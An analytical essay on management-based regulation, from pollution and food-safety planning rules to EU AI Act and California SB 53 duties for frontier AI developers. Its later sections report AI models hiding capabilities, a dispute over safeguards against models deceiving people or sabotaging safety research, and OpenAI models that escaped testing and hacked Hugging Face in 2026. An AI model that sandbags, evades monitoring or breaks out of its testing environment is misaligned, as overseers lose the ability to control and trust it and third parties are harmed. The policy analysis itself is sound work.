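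A clean-up of the Charles River in Boston went better. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson found that water quality improved significantly after EPA set a goal for the whole river, and argued that enforcement was a major reason. The goal had led the agency to concentrate its inspections and legal actions there. This single case fits, but cannot prove, the theory that planning changes little without the threat of a penalty.

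Coglianese and Nash say the effects across the studies ranged from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent. Some studies may have found weak effects because they measured too little. Several people at the conference argued that better management tends to produce small gains in many parts of a plant, and that larger gains may not come until the firm designs its next product. A study that follows one pollutant for a few years could miss both kinds of gain.

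The comparison should also include costs. One participant guessed that the paperwork for EPA's chemical accident rule takes close to 100,000 hours of management time a year and costs tens of millions of dollars. But *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* cites studies of state programmes in which firms said the required planning helped them find cost-effective improvements, though larger firms may have gained more than small ones.

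### Frequent harms and rare disasters

Toxic releases happen every day, and foodborne illness is common enough to measure. With several years of data from thousands of plants, a researcher can detect a moderate change in either and check whether it lasts. Chemical accidents are rarer, which makes them harder to study. Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 of them at more than 15,000 facilities, so most facilities had none. The data were enough for him to conclude that economic, regulatory and community factors all affect accident and injury rates, so a fall in accidents after a new rule could come from any of those factors.

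There is almost no evidence of this kind for disasters on the scale of Bhopal. If an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, at random, and adopts a rule that does nothing, it still has a 61% chance of getting through the next ten years without a disaster. If the rule halves the risk, the chance rises to 78%. Ten years without a disaster are therefore only weak evidence that the rule works. The industry would need about 60 such years before the probability of that record under a useless rule fell to the usual 5% threshold, and by then its technology would be very different.

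When governments adopt a rule just after a disaster, its effect is hard to measure, because the years that follow will usually look better than the years before whether or not the rule works. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* describes, for example, how Norway moved faster towards management-based rules for offshore drilling after 123 people died on the Alexander Kielland platform in 1980. Britain adopted its version, the "safety case", after 167 died on Piper Alpha in 1988. The United States made safety and environmental management systems compulsory after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

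The three systems also differ in how plans are approved. Britain's regulator must approve a safety case, for instance, while Norwegian firms develop their plans with unions and the regulator and need no approval afterwards. Comparing such differences would be useful, but there have been too few disasters to tell which approach works better, and according to the review it is still too early to evaluate any of the systems by their results.

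Researchers can count smaller events, such as leaks, injuries or insurance claims, instead of major accidents. This helps only if the same failures cause both. Better gloves and handrails can reduce burns and falls at a refinery without making an explosion less likely. Inspectors can also examine the quality of hazard analyses, as USDA did in 47 plants, but a good analysis doesn't by itself make a plant safe.

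Scholars who know this evidence well have drawn fairly modest conclusions from it. A chapter in the OECD's *Risk and Regulatory Policy* is among the more positive. It finds that management-based rules can lead firms to change how they behave towards risk. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, call the gains from flexible regulation in general "marginal and at times only potential", and ask whether those gains justify using it more. Coglianese and Nash think management-based strategies deserve more attention because they can work, but consider the results unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to make these strategies its main approach to environmental protection.

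## How AI developers' duties compare

AI laws that require risk management are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, as Bennear did for pollution planning. The laws differ in how much a plan must contain, who checks it and what the penalties are for failure. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment. Another part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and California's SB 53 covers developers of similar models.

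### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 9 applies to the provider, the firm that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assist the police, and those that serve as safety components in products such as lifts.

The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life. It has to identify foreseeable risks, evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, watch for new ones once the system is on the market, and take measures against these risks (Coglianese and Crum, *Leashes, not guardrails*, 2025). It must also consider how much knowledge and training it can expect users to have.

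Under Article 9, a provider should first design risks out as far as it can, then add controls for the rest, and also give users information and training. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act does not put a number on "acceptable", so an inspector may find that word as hard to apply as "appropriate" in TURA.

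Providers must both carry out and document this process. For most of the listed uses, they certify their own compliance, and the authorities can ask for the documents later. Some biometric systems and many products need an assessment by an outside body. The maximum fine for most firms is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that one reason for the delay was to give firms access to technical standards and guidelines first. Legislators had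 written a general duty and then found that firms needed more specific criteria to meet it.

### The most capable models in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. These duties have applied since August 2025.

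A voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail. Developers that do not sign it must show that they comply in another adequate way. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets measurable tiers of risk, states which safeguards each tier needs and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. The developer must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other dangers, and should not release a model unless it has judged the risks acceptable.

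The developer also writes a report for each model on how it applied the framework. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, receives both the framework and the report but does not approve them in advance. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has looked for qualified ones and found none.

The maximum fine is again 3% of turnover or €15 million, and the Act allowed the Commission to impose it from August 2026. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

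### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a written account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law therefore mandates both planning and implementation, as HACCP does.

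The framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer only has to describe its approach to each topic. SB 53 does not set a threshold or require any particular safeguard. A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

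No agency approves the framework. Unlike a TURA plan, it is public, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets or security. When a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

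Employees who manage these risks may report violations to the Attorney General, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against them. Coglianese and Lazer recommended this protection.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest firm covered, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. If following the framework would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million, a single violation would be cheaper even if the developer were certain to pay the full penalty. Damage to its reputation, or a finding of several violations, could make violating the framework cost more than the delay.

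| | Article 9 | EU duties for systemic-risk models, with the code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must plan** | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models above about 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| **Who sees the plan** | Authorities on request | AI Office | The public, with redactions |
| **Outside checking** | Required for some systems | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
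| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation |
| **In force in December 2026** | No | Yes | Yes |

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Congress could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The House's FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance (2026). As introduced, it would also have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors,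 published a summary of a revised version that lets stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Senate draft would override state laws, but it would also place a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

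### The argument from variety

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI in general is the kind of technology for which management-based regulation works best. AI tools recommend films, detect tumours and steer cars, and they differ in design and training data as well as purpose. Developers also keep changing them. Coglianese and Crum compare prescriptive rules to guardrails, which keep traffic on a known route, and management-based rules to a leash, which allows exploration while someone holds it.

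A fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a regulator bans AI developers from using race as a variable, a model can still discriminate through variables that correlate with race, such as postcodes, and the ban may stop the developer from checking for this. A duty to look for discrimination and correct it would address the problem more directly.

Coglianese and Crum don't reject other regulatory instruments altogether. A regulator can reasonably hold an AI-assisted brake to the same performance test as any other brake, and might also require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. Such rules need a well-defined risk, and Coglianese and Crum think they will be harder to write for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

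They, too, think a duty to plan is not enough. They warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" of analysis and planning. They therefore want regulators or third parties to audit firms, with access to information about how a model was trained and how it works. For tools with a poor safety record, they suggest that a regulator might have to approve the firm's plan. They think an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more nighttime testing of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

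Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's study of pollution planning and Minor and Parrett's study of a juice safety rule as evidence that management-based regulation can reduce risk. But the effect Bennear found faded, and the juice rule also set a pathogen standard, so the studies support Coglianese and Crum's call for oversight better than they support planning duties alone.

### How well the argument fits frontier developers

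Much of the variety that Coglianese and Crum describe is among uses of AI. SB 53 and the EU's duties for systemic-risk models apply to the few developers of the most capable models, so the two-by-two test has to be repeated for those developers.

Measurement is at least as hard for AI developers as for meat packers. A regulator cannot wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them, so it would have to test the models. Coglianese and Crum point out that harmful outputs can be too numerous or too hard to define, and that an outside regulator may find them practically impossible to monitor.

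A model may also hide its capabilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework provides for safeguards against this. Repeating a measurement, which worked for pollution in Gujarat, helps much less if the model hides the same ability each time.

A regulator could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training. Legislators in the EU and California already use computing power to decide which models their rules cover. But limiting it would be a poor way to limit danger, because developers can use better methods to make a model more capable without more computing power. Because California's threshold could go out of date, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year.

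Frontier developers are less clearly heterogeneous. They are few, build broadly similar models with similar methods, and already manage risk in similar ways. California's legislature noted when it passed SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, finds that safety frameworks recur across American and international legislation, and observes that the proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. But Coglianese and Lazer also count rapid change as heterogeneity, and frontier models change very quickly. The case for management-based regulation of these firms therefore rests much more on the speed of change than on differences between them.

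USDA had too many plants to review every food safety plan promptly, but an agency with a dozen frontier AI frameworks could study each one closely, question the staff who wrote it and compare it with the others. Approval would still go out of date as models changed, but the agency could approve each framework and then review important changes to it, without approving every model.

The assumption that firms know best how to control their risks is also weaker for AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise, and they probably know more than government. But a meat packer can look up the temperature that kills *Salmonella*, and AI developers have no equivalent for many of the risks they are supposed to control. OpenAI, for instance, has said it lacks a definitive way to assess whether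 a model can work independently for long periods, and relies on proxy tests.

### The case for more prescriptive rules

These doubts make prescriptive rules more attractive for frontier developers than for AI as a whole. One rule for a few similar firms is unlikely to be far too strict for some and far too lax for others. An inspector can also check definite requirements, such as a rule that every developer must have outsiders test a model before release or must protect its unreleased models to a set standard. A firm whose safeguards mainly benefit other people has good reason to write a weak plan, and a government may not want to wait for a catastrophe to find out that the plans were too weak.

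The usual reply is that prescriptive rules would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for such rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* argues that a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better rules later. A legislature is also unlikely to know which safeguards work if developers themselves are unsure.

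The reply is convincing against rules about how to train or design a model, but less so against requirements for outside testing, good records and strong security, which should stay useful as models change. A legislature can impose these requirements without knowing which safeguard is best. Several of them would also make a management-based rule work better, because a regulator could use them to check whether the developer's own analysis is any good.

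### Whether developers follow their frameworks

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. Nolan reports that OpenAI denied any violation and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which its proxy tests had not found.

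OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Either way, the dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. A developer writes its own binding commitments, so vague wording reduces its risk of a penalty. It can also wait until a model has triggered the rule to explain what it meant. If an agency had to approve frameworks, it could have asked about the wording before then.

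The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Codex allegation came from an outside group that had compared published documents. This method can reveal a contradiction, but not a hazard that OpenAI left out of both documents.

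A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, a coalition of attorneys general said the breach lasted days and alleged that the model had operated without adequate safeguards. Yet California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

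SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. An incident must involve death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model can therefore break into another company's systems without its developer having to tell the state. This is a poor design for a law meant to produce evidence, because a regulator can learn from smaller incidents before a disaster.

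SB 53's other duties do not depend on that threshold. A developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and the developer must follow that framework. OpenAI therefore had to follow its framework even if it did not have to report the hack.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the company might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also benefit if stricter rules held back competitors. A regulator would have to judge the proposed changes on their merits, whatever the company's motives.

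California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the hack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, his office announced. He sued the company in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's summary, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Bonta also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, 2026), a much older legal claim than anything in SB 53. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.
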